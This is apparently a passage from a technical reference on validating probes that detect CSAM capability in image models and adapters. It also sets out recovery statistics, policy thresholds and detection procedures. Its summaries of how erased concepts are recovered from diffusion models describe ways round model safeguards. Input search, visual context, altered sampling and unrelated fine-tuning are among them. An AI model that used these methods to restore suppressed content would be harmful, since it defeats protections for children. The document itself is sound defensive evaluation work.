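*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents control tasks as a way to check whether a probe's success reflects the representation. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) identified a weakness in them. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that random labels don't guarantee that a control task measures only the probe's capacity, because the representation may contain the information the task needs. In the portrait example, a high control score could mean that the probe memorizes easily or that the model represents individual faces clearly. In either case, the tester should use new people for the final test.

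A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can shuffle the real labels within groups that share the suspected feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether patching an internal state of a language model will succeed. Success was more common at earlier positions in the text, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between labels and position but removed any others. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for another.

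The same method works for adapters. Suppose 80% of the skateboarding adapters have rank 64 and 20% have rank 32, and the proportions are reversed for the other adapters. Shuffling within each rank preserves these proportions, so a classifier that uses only the rank still reaches an AUROC of 0.80. If the real probe reaches 0.92, it beats that classifier by only 0.12, compared with 0.42 over guessing.

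A related control is to try to predict the training recipe from the same internal data. If that fails, as it did for u₁, the classifier is unlikely to be relying on the recipe. When Africa and colleagues randomized the captions, recognition of the subject did not get worse. But they used only ranks 8, 16 and 32, and about a third of the public adapters with a known rank in their survey used a different one. The control would be more convincing if it covered the full range of ranks and several kinds of training software.

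Holding out an entire dataset tests whether a probe relies on dataset shortcuts. The tester trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each has been held out. When Africa and colleagues tested a bird detector on birds from an unfamiliar dataset, they included butterflies from that dataset among the negatives. Without them, the detector could have scored well just by recognizing the dataset. The detector did clearly worse on the unfamiliar birds, and that lower result is the more realistic guide to performance on new material.

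None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe detects, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. For a proxy, the tester can check by intervening. With w as the probe's weights and h as the activation, the operation

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)·w

removes everything the probe can detect. Take w = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and h = (0.8, 0.2, 0.9), the values for the owl in eyeglasses at the start of this reference. Then w·h is 2.9 and ‖w‖² is 6.5, so the tester subtracts 0.446 times w. This leaves h′ = (0.13, 0.42, 0.01), for which w·h′ is zero apart from rounding.

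The tester makes this change at every position and step, lets the run finish and counts the pictures with eyeglasses. Suppose 90 of 100 owls wore eyeglasses before the change and 15 do afterwards, while the owls themselves look normal. As a control, the tester should separately remove an equally large component in a random direction. If 88 owls still wear eyeglasses after that, the model evidently depends on the probe's direction, and the drop to 15 is not just general damage. If most owls keep their eyeglasses after the probe's direction is removed, the probe may have found a by-product that the model doesn't use, or the information may also travel by another route, such as a U-Net's skip connections.

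### Known positives and small samples

The only published test on known positives is the one by Suriyakumar and colleagues, in which Gaussian probing detected every CSAM-specialized adapter. How much that proves depends on the number of adapters. If the true recall is R and the cases are independent, the chance of detecting all n of them is Rⁿ. The lower 95% confidence bound is the value of R at which this chance falls to 5%:

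R = 0.05^(1/n)

| Base model | Adapters, all detected | Lower bound on recall | Lower bound if the probe had missed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 85% | 76% |
| SDXL | 34 | 92% | 87% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 96% | 94% |

A probe that misses 15% of such adapters would therefore still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding all 18. Supporting a claim of at least 99% recall would take 299 positives without a miss. Combining the three samples gives 126 adapters and a bound of almost 98%, but there were three separate classifiers, and the combined figure could hide a weak one.

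The bounds also assume independence, which is doubtful for adapters. One person may train several versions on the same pictures or save the same training run at different stages. Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold the origin of the adapters for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many are related. Suppose the 18 adapters were really six families of three, and the probe always detected all of a family or none of it. There would then be only six independent cases, and the lower bound would be 61%. For partial dependence, a standard approximation is

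effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the 18 adapters count as nine, and the bound is 72%.

Cross-validation can make this worse. Suriyakumar and colleagues divided the adapters into five parts, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation, so each test part contained only three or four of the 18 positives. If two versions of the same adapter fall in different parts, the classifier is tested on a near-copy of an adapter it was trained on. Keeping related adapters in the same part avoids this, but the custodian has to know which ones are related.

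The 18 results also come from five classifiers, any two of which share most of their training data, so their mistakes are likely to be similar. A platform would deploy a sixth classifier trained on all the data, which leaves no positives to test it on. Suriyakumar and colleagues also compared several ways of combining layers, and a different one performed best on each base model. Choosing a method by its score on the same data makes that score too optimistic, but the differences were small, so relatedness is probably the bigger problem.

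A confidence bound also applies only to adapters like those in the sample. Authorities are more likely to hold adapters that were easy to find, and these may be easier for the probe to detect.

### A blind test by the custodian

Suriyakumar and colleagues could test on real positives because the adapters stayed with authorized entities throughout. They do not describe the test as blind. A blind version would remove some of the doubts about their result without giving anyone new access to the adapters. It could work as follows:

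1. The tester fixes everything about the probe, including the layer, the starting noise and the threshold, and gives the custodian a dated copy.
2. The custodian inspects the code and installs it on a computer without a network connection.
3. A member of the custodian's staff assembles the test set, gives each file a random number and keeps the key. The set contains positives, ordinary adapters and adapters for adult content.
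4. A colleague who has not seen the key runs the probe.
5. The custodian returns one score per numbered file, and no activations, weights or file names.
6. The tester records which files the probe flags. Only then does the custodian open the key and report the number of hits and false alarms in each group.

The tester cannot adjust the threshold to suit the answers, and the operator cannot treat suspected positives differently. Returning a single number per file also limits how much information about the adapters could leak.

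The test's value depends on the negatives, because poorly chosen ones would let the probe succeed by detecting the adapters' source. The custodian should match positives and negatives as closely as possible on base model, rank and training software, and the negatives should include harmless and adult-content adapters from the same sources as the positives. The custodian should also report related adapters as families so that readers can calculate a realistic bound.

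Each set of positives can support only one fully blind test. Once the tester has seen the results and changed the probe, a second run on the same files partly tests how well the changes fit those files. Because there are so few positives, the custodian might hold some back to test a later version of the probe.

A probe trained only on proxies, such as Africa and colleagues' age detector, needs no positives for training, so a custodian could use all of them to test it. The results would show for the first time how a detector trained on harmless adapters performs on the real target. Africa and colleagues say they hope law-enforcement and trust-and-safety partners will evaluate their method, but no such results have appeared.

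A custodian, especially a hotline, would also find u₁ easier to compute, because it needs little computing power and no denoising. Computing limits have already affected one test. Suriyakumar and colleagues used only four noise arrays per adapter for FLUX.1-dev, partly because of the model's size and partly because of security restrictions on working with the CSAM-specialized adapters.

### Lawful generation

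Only an authorized tester who generates images can show whether a probe's score predicts what a base model will produce. The tester can generate few images if the models are well chosen. The sample needs models with low, middling and high scores, because testing only high-scoring models would reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

The tester should fix the generation procedure in advance and use it for every model, because the result depends heavily on effort, as it did in Kale and colleagues' experiments. A probe that predicts the results of ordinary runs well might still predict those of more determined attempts badly. The tester could publish only a result for each model at each level of effort and keep the prompts and images private.

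Such a study could also test the proxies. Suppose an institution ranks 12 base models by their actual ability to produce the prohibited combination. Other researchers could rank the same models by how well they generate each harmless combination, such as children in glasses or elderly skateboarders. If a proxy's ranking closely matches the institution's, testers could reasonably use that proxy for similar models in future, and they could stop using proxies whose rankings differ. Until someone makes that comparison, the choice of proxy remains a matter of judgement.

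## What a negative result can establish

Suppose a tester runs a validated probe on a base model and gets a low score for the combination of interest. The model may lack the concept, but the low score has at least four other possible causes, and each calls for a different follow-up test.

| What the low score may mean | Further test |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept | No single test; look for agreement between different kinds of reading, lawful pictures of each component and training records |
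| The concept is there, but a linear probe can't read it | A small nonlinear probe on the same activations, with a control task |
| The tester read the wrong layer or step, or gave the model the wrong input | The same method at other layers and steps, with prompts and with noised photographs, on harmless concepts the model can draw |
| The model has both components but doesn't yet combine them | Separate probes for the components, then harmless pairs of similar rarity, before and after a little more training |
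| The probe learned from an unrepresentative proxy | Probes trained on other proxies, and a custodian's test on known positives |

The tester should first run a positive control by applying the same procedure to a harmless pair that the model demonstrably draws, such as an elderly person skateboarding. If the probe misses the skateboarder too, the low score for the prohibited pair is almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability. If the probe finds the skateboarder easily, the layer, step and type of probe are probably adequate, but the prohibited pair may still differ from the harmless one in a way that matters.

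The tester can't lawfully make prompted runs for the prohibited pair, so most of these follow-ups rule out an explanation only for harmless substitutes.

### Erased concepts as a test case

Researchers can use concept erasure to check how often a model that appears to lack a capability actually lacks it. For example, after a developer edits a model to stop it generating images of churches, prompts for a church produce other images. Because images of churches are harmless, researchers can then test whether the model could still generate one.

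*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit breaks the link between the prompt and a concept, such as a church, so the model generates something else but retains the ability to generate a church. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of churches unlikely. The prompt still guides the model towards a church, but the model generates the nearest image that remains likely. Ordinary prompts give a negative result in both cases.

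Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting ten objects (including churches, golf balls and French horns) and three artists' styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). They used four families of tests. The first searches for inputs that still produce the concept, the second supplies visual context, and the third alters the sampling process. The fourth tracks what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

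The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept in the first three families. The last column shows how often it recognized unrelated concepts that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Input search | Visual context | Altered sampling | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
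| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven edits look successful under ordinary prompts, but the small differences between them are a misleading guide to how well each edit withstands input search. Input search recovered the concept from ESD-u five times as often as from Task Vector, even though ESD-u appeared to remove it more thoroughly under ordinary prompts.

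No single test detected all the remaining capability. STEREO resisted input search well but was less resistant when given visual context. Task Vector also resisted input search, but it could still fill in missing parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognizably. In some cases, altered sampling produced a church again after two different input searches had failed to.

Some of these percentages probably overstate how much the edited models had retained. The visual context came from the unedited model, which had already begun to draw the concept. For altered sampling, Lu and colleagues ran the model several times and kept the image that best matched the concept. The input search in the table uses a technique developed to teach models new subjects, so a success doesn't strictly prove that the old knowledge survived. The search failed against gradient ascent, but gradient ascent had also damaged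 the model in general.

That damage fits a pattern in which the most resistant methods also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. If a developer reports removing a concept but nearby concepts still work perfectly, avoidance is the more likely explanation, although this is only weak evidence.

The fourth family of tests broadly supported the distinction. As gradient ascent and Task Vector got stronger, the model tended to produce one consistent substitute for the erased concept, while the two ESD methods led to more varied pictures. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

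The distinction affects which input to use when probing. If an edit only breaks the link from the prompt to the concept, a probe would probably score low on prompted runs and high on noised photographs of the concept. Using both inputs could therefore expose some cases of avoidance without generating anything. For the prohibited pair, though, lawful photographs exist only of the separate components.

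Lu and colleagues studied objects and styles but not verbs, relationships or abstract ideas, so it is less certain that their results apply to joint representations.

Other work also finds that ordinary prompts are too narrow a test. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, adds prompts that describe a concept without naming it. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, on which many methods that had passed text-prompt tests failed when given other kinds of input. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks safe with one random seed may reproduce the erased concept with another.

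### Internal readings of erased models

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, audited erased models through their activations, which is closer to what a tester for CSAM capability would do. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original model and applied them to both the original and edited models, so that the two could be compared on the same features. They identified features that responded less to a concept after erasure, then tested whether intervening on a few dozen of them brought the concept back. As a control, they intervened on randomly chosen features.

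Cats came back in 62% to 81% of images under five erasure methods and in 10% under a sixth. The random interventions brought them back in at most 6%. Among artists' styles, Seurat's returned in 55% to 94% of images under the five methods tested, Van Gogh's returned in at most 15% under three methods, and Monet's did not return under any of six.

The zeros for Monet are weaker evidence of removal than they look. The detector recognized Monet's style in only 47% of the original model's pictures, so it may have missed faint traces in those made after the model was edited. The high figures are probably somewhat too high, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing layers and reported whichever gave the stronger result.

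The two studies also got different results for Van Gogh's style after erasure with UCE. Shi and colleagues' intervention restored it in only 15% of images, but in Lu and colleagues' experiments it re-emerged readily from visual context. A tester using only the first method might have concluded that the style was mostly gone.

Shi and colleagues say that a null result applies only to the direction and strength of the intervention they tested. They also qualify their successes, because their interventions carried information from the original model and the edited model may have built the concept partly from that information. Some outputs contained only a texture or a part of the target.

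The audit depends on finished images of the concept, so it is useful here mainly as an example of how a null result from one internal method can mislead.

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined the erasure of objects and other concepts in three video generators. Every erasure method tested left some capacity to produce the concept. Methods that changed only the input left the most, and methods that changed the weights left less. In some videos the concept was missing from the early frames and gradually reappeared later, so a negative result based on the opening frames would have been wrong for the whole clip.

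Xie and colleagues argue that what they recovered must have come from the model, because they left its weights unchanged. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since they also needed example videos of the concept to guide the search. They could strengthen it by running the same search for a concept the model had never learned. They accept that a failed search doesn't prove the concept has been removed.

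### Concepts that return after unrelated training

An erased concept can also return without anyone trying to recover it. In one experiment in *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased automobiles, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on other objects chosen at random. The table shows how often an automatic classifier recognized the erased objects in images generated from prompts for them.

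| Erasure method | After erasure | After unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Two other methods, SHS and SalUn, had not reliably erased the objects. The paper describes a modest return for MACE in all four tasks, but its figures for objects show none.

EraseDiff is the most worrying case for a tester because its results were almost entirely negative before the fine-tuning and almost entirely positive afterwards. SDD also started at zero but ended between the two extremes.

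UCE looks robust in this fine-tuning test, but it did worst against input search in Lu and colleagues' study. The results are compatible because UCE rewrites the cross-attention weights to map the concept's name to something more general. Unrelated training apparently doesn't repair that link, but input search can reach the concept without it. A tester who ran only the fine-tuning test would have wrongly concluded that the concept was gone.

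UCE's stability may also have limits. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites experiments by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content under every method they examined.

After the unrelated fine-tuning, models sometimes produced an erased object when prompted for something else, such as an automobile when prompted for an airplane. Four of the seven methods, including UCE, had this problem in at least one task. A tester should therefore check again for inadvertent production (Thorn's category 2b) after fine-tuning, even if the model still passes a test for production on request (2a).

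Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return of erased concepts with a simplified linear model. Erasure sets the weights to zero along certain directions, and fine-tuning then moves the weights along directions that suit the new pictures. Unless the two sets of directions are perpendicular, fine-tuning also moves the weights along the erased directions. For example, if the erased direction is (0, 1) and fine-tuning moves the weights along (0.98, 0.2), a movement of length 5 shifts them by 1 in the erased direction.

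Exact perpendicularity is unlikely in practice, so some return is to be expected in this model. But the theory gives only a minimum size for the change, which isn't enough to tell whether the change rebuilds a recognizable automobile. The model also assumes a linear denoiser, and real denoisers are not linear.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't show

Erasure hides an ability that a model already had. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that a model can also acquire an ability some time before ordinary prompts reveal it.

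Researchers trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. With ordinary prompting, some of the five training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others kept failing. When the researchers intervened on the model's internal representations or exaggerated the input, all five runs produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. An ordinary prompting test between about 6,000 and 8,000 steps would therefore have given a false negative.

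Neither alternative worked before about 6,000 steps, and both began to work at about the same time. This suggests that the earlier failures occurred because the model lacked the capability, and that agreement between different kinds of test can be informative.

Vague captions made ordinary tests less reliable. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from half of the captions for red triangles and then asked for blue triangles. After 2,000 training steps, ordinary prompts still failed in three of the five runs, although exaggerated input had worked in all five since about step 1,000. Real captions also leave out a lot, so a large model may similarly be able to produce images that a plain request doesn't elicit.

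The researchers also trained a model on celebrity portraits that included no women in hats. Ordinary prompts never produced a woman in a hat within 2 million training steps, but internal interventions did. Kale and colleagues drew the same distinction between propensity and capability in their experiments with hair colour and eyeglasses.

Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general have hidden capabilities of this kind. Their evidence comes mostly from synthetic shapes. They acknowledge that they assumed concepts correspond to linear directions, and that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational. The 2026 erasure studies show that larger models can also have abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. But someone had deliberately suppressed those abilities, so the studies don't show how often abilities are hidden without such suppression.

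A linear probe might detect a hidden ability of this kind earlier than prompting would, since simple linear interventions were enough to elicit it. But the component probes might respond just as strongly at 4,000 steps, when the model had learned both colour and size but still couldn't combine them.

### How far a negative should lower the probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has the capability after a negative result. Let π be the tester's probability before the test, R the probe's recall and S its specificity, which is the share of incapable models that it correctly passes. Then

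P(capable | negative) = π(1 − R) / [π(1 − R) + (1 − π)S]

Suppose a probe has 85% recall and 96% specificity, and the prior probability that a model can produce prohibited output is 0.90. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are capable, and the probe misses 135 of them. It correctly returns a negative for 96 of the other 100. Of the 231 negatives, 135 are wrong, so a negative result lowers the probability that a model is capable only from 0.90 to 0.58. With a prior of 0.50, the same result lowers it to 0.14.

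A prior of 0.90 is plausible for a general-purpose model that draws both components well and has combined most of the harmless pairs a tester tried. People most want to clear models like this, but after a single negative result, such a model is still more likely than not to have the capability.

The result also depends heavily on recall:

| Assumed recall | Prior of 0.90 falls to | Prior of 0.50 falls to |
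|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 85% | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 98% | 0.16 | 0.02 |

To get from 0.90 to below 0.05 with one test, the probe would need a recall of about 99.4%.

Nobody has measured this recall for base models, so the 85% is an assumption. It happens to equal the lower confidence bound for the smallest sample of CSAM-specialized adapters, but that bound concerns specialization, not an ordinary base model's ability to combine two concepts. In the Gaussian probing study, Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work for pretrained models. A tester who reports a probability for a base model should therefore give a range based on several assumed recalls.

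Repeating the test helps if the readings fail for different reasons. Three independent negatives at 85% recall and 96% specificity lower a prior of 0.90 to 0.03. But suppose all three probes learned from the same kind of proxy, and 10% of capable models represent the prohibited pair so differently that every such probe misses them. If each probe still has an overall recall of 85%, the probability after two negatives is 0.50, and a third negative doesn't lower it further. At that point the tester would learn more from a probe trained on a different proxy.

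### What later changes can add

A negative result applies to one set of weights. If those weights are public, anyone can change them, and the result doesn't carry over to the new version. Creţu and colleagues showed in their Pokémon experiment that fine-tuning can even add a concept the original model could not have learned.

Merging has a similar effect. Someone who averages the weights of two models gets a third that neither developer tested. Adapters make this even simpler, because users can load several at once:

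W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Suppose one adapter specializes in elderly faces and another in skateboarding. Each might score low for "elderly skateboarder" when a platform screens it alone, but the two combined could generate an image of one. Suriyakumar and colleagues explicitly exclude combined adapters and merged models from what Gaussian probing is meant to detect.

A tester could probe a particular combination of adapters the same way they would probe a single one, but the number of combinations makes it hard to test them all. A platform with 100,000 adapters for one base model has about 5 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups or the different strengths at which users can apply each adapter.

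If a developer keeps the weights private, a negative result remains valid for that model until the next update, when the developer can repeat the test. The fine-tuning results are a good reason to repeat it even when the update is unrelated to the concept, especially if the model's safety depends on erasure.

A report of a negative result should identify the exact file, preferably by its cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anything in the file does). It should also say whether the developer had applied concept erasure, since the low score might then reflect avoidance.

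### When a negative is strong

The best evidence that a model lacks a capability combines internal readings with knowledge of the training data. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier image generator whose developers removed pictures of people from its training data and then failed to get any from it by prompting. If the training records are reliable and lawful tests show that the model can't draw recognizable people, the prior for the prohibited combination is already low. At a prior of 0.05, one negative result with the recall and specificity assumed above reduces the probability to 0.008. Most of the reassurance comes from the training data, and the probe is mainly a check for anything the filtering missed.

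Creţu and colleagues point out that a model like that is much less useful than an ordinary generator. It might suit a company that only needs pictures of furniture. Few general-purpose models will qualify, because their developers rarely exclude all images of people and automatic filters miss some.

For models that can draw people, a strong negative result depends more on the readings. They should cover different types of input and more than one layer, with probes that come from different proxies. They also need high recall on positives that resemble the target in rarity, type of binding and filtering history. If such readings detect almost every harmless pair the model can draw and all give low scores for the prohibited pair, the model probably doesn't represent that pair in the same way. This result would justify more confidence than any number of refused or failed prompts.

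An authorized institution, whose readings could include prompted runs, might report a negative result like this: "For the file with the hash given above, three readings that used different inputs and proxies showed no sign that the model represents the two concepts as one subject. The same readings detected 19 of 20 harmless pairs that the model can draw, but their recall for the prohibited pair is unknown. The result does not cover any fine-tuned or merged version of the file, or its use with adapters."

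## Turning a probe score into a decision

A platform, a developer and a police investigator could run the same probe on the same file, get the same score, and be right to act differently. The right action depends on how common the capability is among the models they examine and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### A platform screening uploads

A platform has to choose whether to publish an adapter, hold it for review, refer it to an authorized body or remove it. Missing an adapter with prohibited capability does more harm than holding a lawful one by mistake, because the platform can't recall copies already downloaded, while a hold delays the maker of a lawful adapter by only a few days. Banning someone or reporting them to the police by mistake does much more harm than a delay, so those steps need stronger evidence.

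Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are specialized for CSAM. A probe with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate flags all 100 and 999 of the others, so about 9% of its 1,099 flags are correct. At a 4% false positive rate, close to the figure for ordinary adapters on FLUX.1-dev, the probe produces 4,096 flags, of which about 2% are correct.

Lower recall hardly changes these percentages. With 85% recall and a 1% false positive rate, 8% of flags are correct, but 15 abusive adapters go online. A platform therefore can't use the accuracy of its flags to estimate how many abusive adapters it misses.

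For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a probe's rate is that low, a tester would need to run it on about 3,000 lawful adapters without a false alarm. Suriyakumar and colleagues had at most about 2,000 in their CSAM experiment.

To set a threshold, the platform can compare costs. It should act when the probability that an adapter is specialized exceeds

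C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

where C_wrong is the cost of acting against a lawful adapter and C_missed is the cost of failing to act against an abusive one. If publishing an abusive adapter is 200 times as bad as holding a lawful one, the platform should hold anything above 0.5%. Once the file is offline, waiting costs little. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a delayed one, the threshold for a ban is 90%.

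A classifier's output is usually not the probability this formula needs. A classifier trained on equal numbers of specialized and lawful adapters might give a file a score of 0.95, which means odds of 19 to 1. Among the uploads in the example, the odds before testing are 1 to 999. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.019, or a probability just under 2%, which is high enough for a hold but far too low for a ban. This figure also assumes that the classifier's probabilities were accurate for its training mix, which is hard to check with a few dozen positives.

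| Action | Evidence that can justify it |
|---|---|
| Hold the file | One score above a low threshold |
| Have staff review it | The same score |
| Refer it to an authorized body | Agreement between different readings, or a high score with suspicious metadata |
| Remove it and ban the uploader | A match with a known abusive model, or confirmation from the authorized body |

### Adding a second reading

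Suppose the platform adds another test, with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and refers only files that both tests flag. If the tests' errors are independent, the new test flags 20 of the 999 false alarms and 95 of the 100 specialized adapters. The platform then refers 115 files, 83% of which are specialized adapters.

Independence here means that a lawful adapter that triggers one test is no more likely than any other lawful adapter to trigger the other, and that the same holds for misses. This is a strong assumption, because both tests might respond to adult adapters that feature young-looking performers. The benefit shrinks quickly as their false alarms overlap:

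| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | Files both tests flag | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 115 | 83% |
| 30% | 395 | 24% |
| 100% | 1,094 | 9% |

Gaussian probing and u₁ made partly different mistakes on harmless subjects, which is encouraging, but nobody has published how much their mistakes overlap on adult content. A platform can lawfully measure this overlap on ordinary and adult adapters.

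The order of the tests affects only how much computing power they take. Suppose the test with 95% recall reads u₁, which takes little computing power. If the platform runs it first, only 2,093 files go on to Gaussian probing instead of 100,000. The five specialized adapters that the first test misses are not among them.

### Adult adapters that may have the wrong label

A probe's alarm on an adult adapter may be correct even if it is counted as false. Suriyakumar and colleagues sorted their SDXL adapters using uploaders' metadata, software that classified the example images, and users' flags, none of which shows what was in the training set.

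Wrong labels distort the measured error rate. If a probe flags 12 of 600 adapters labeled as adult, its false positive rate appears to be 2%. If five of the 12 were trained on CSAM, the true rate is 7 in 595, or 1.2%. Wrong labels in the training data are more harmful because they train the classifier to treat abusive adapters as lawful.

A platform can investigate a flagged adapter without running it. Staff can start with the title, tags, training notes and the uploader's other files, though innocent metadata proves little because the uploader wrote it. They can also use software to check the example images already on the site. If those images appear to be CSAM, the platform has to follow its reporting procedure. Staff can ask the uploader where the training pictures came from, but they should not ask for the pictures.

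The platform can also compare the file's hash with lists of known abusive models. A match identifies the file, but the lack of a match is almost uninformative because a cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies. Kale and colleagues call for hashes that tolerate small changes. Sharing one list would also spare each platform the legal risk and distress of searching for such models itself.

If the file remains suspicious, the platform can refer it to an authorized body. That body may take months to respond, and the platform can keep the file offline under its own rules in the meantime.

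### The risk of removing lawful adult content

Refusing every suspicious file protects children but harms people who make lawful adult material. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 uploads are for adult content, and the false positive rate is 4% for those and 0.5% for other lawful uploads. The platform then wrongly holds about 800 adult adapters and 400 others. Adult adapters make up a fifth of the uploads but two-thirds of the mistakes, which the average false positive rate of 1.2% would not show.

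Defenders of a low threshold can reply that a platform has no duty to host anyone's adapter, and that an abusive adapter can harm real children. This is a strong argument for temporary holds but a weaker one for permanent removal, especially if several large platforms use the same probe and a creator loses access to all of them at once.

Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that automated filtering "could easily drift towards forms of censorship" without clear policies and human oversight. They note that a platform could allow moderate adult content while banning anything that involves minors. The platform would have to write that rule before choosing a threshold. It should also give uploaders a way to appeal, set a time limit on holds, and publish how many decisions it reverses.

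Drawings are especially hard to judge. Civitai, a platform that hosts other people's image models, told Thorn that it struggled to set consistent rules for stylized and anime-style images of children and sent hard cases to senior moderators. A more accurate probe would not solve this, because the moderators first have to agree on what counts as a violation.

### A developer deciding on a release

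A developer can publish a model's weights, offer the model only as a service, or delay release to do more work on it. If the model can produce prohibited output, publishing its weights is a worse mistake than offering it as a service, because the developer can't take the weights back. With a service, the developer can add filters or withdraw the model later.

The base-rate problem is reversed here, because most general-purpose models may well be capable of producing prohibited output. Under the assumptions used earlier for a negative result (a prior of 0.90, 85% recall and a 4% false positive rate), a positive result raises the probability that the model is capable to 0.995. A developer who would withhold the weights at 0.995 should probably withhold them at 0.90 too, even without the probe result.

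A probe is useful for comparing versions of a model. If the developer filters the training data and the score falls, the filtering may have helped, provided that scores for harmless pairs also track what each version can draw. A high score can justify withholding the weights until an authorized tester examines the model. Developers need more than a low score to justify release, because the score covers only that version and nobody knows the probe's recall for base models.

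AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, even if testers gain stronger legal powers. Offenders keep trying to misuse models after release, particularly open-weight models they can run on their own computers. A developer that publishes weights therefore also depends on the platforms that later host adapters for those weights.

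### An investigator or a regulator

An investigator may have to decide which of thousands of seized files to examine first, and later whether to accuse someone. A miss does more harm in the first decision, because an important file may be left until last, while a false positive does more harm in the second, because an innocent person could be arrested.

The same score can be much stronger evidence in an investigation than on a platform. If one in five adapters on a suspect's computer is specialized for CSAM, a flag from a probe with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate is 96% likely to be correct, compared with 9% for the platform. The one-in-five figure has to come from evidence other than the probe, and a defence lawyer would have good reason to challenge it.

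A high score can justify moving a file up the queue or sending it to a specialist. It should not be the main proof of a crime, especially since police may lawfully test the file directly. It also doesn't show who trained the adapter, or whether the person who had it knew what it was.

A regulator usually has to judge a company's whole procedure, so it needs error rates more than individual scores. One high score might still justify a request for information or an authorized test. Kale and colleagues recommend that regulators assess how platforms prevent the distribution of abusive models. They caution that narrow requirements may soon be out of date and that broad ones may lead to inconsistent enforcement. A rule that set a maximum false positive rate would also need to set a minimum recall, because otherwise a platform could comply by raising its threshold until it flagged almost nothing.

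### What companies do now

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects what 11 AI companies reported about their child-safety work up to April 2025. Thorn did not verify the companies' answers.

Civitai had not begun to assess new uploads for CSAM capability before hosting them. It used software to check metadata, tags, file names and example images for signs of minors, and relied on user reports to find abusive models. It had removed 282 models that could produce CSAM or other sexually exploitative material involving children, and restored 15 after adding mitigations. It also checked its collection daily against its own list of hashes of removed models.

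Users had sent Civitai 13,156 reports about models. If each report had concerned a different model, about 2% would have led to a removal. The true share of reported models that were removed is probably higher, because several people may report the same model, but user reports evidently also produce many false alarms.

Civitai acknowledged that its lack of formal stress testing might delay detection. It had experimented with running models on fixed prompts and classifying the output, and expected to launch a beta version later in 2025. That method generates images, so it could not lawfully include requests for CSAM. Thorn (2025) had listed assessing models before hosting them as part of Civitai's unfinished work in both July 2024 and January 2025.

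Invoke, which makes image-generation software, used Thorn's list of hashes to block models that Thorn had verified as optimized for producing CSAM. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had not yet assessed its own models for CSAM capability before hosting them.

Anthropic and Mistral AI reported assessing all newly hosted models for child-safety risks. Neither offered a model that generated images, so these figures provide no evidence about how companies test image generators. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to assessing models before hosting them and to working with law enforcement on lawful tests where possible.

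Thorn concluded in October 2025 that sites hosting other people's models were not consistently evaluating uploads before hosting them (Thorn, *Safety by Design*, 2025). That December, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol, written with the AI Security Institute, for developers and model hosts.

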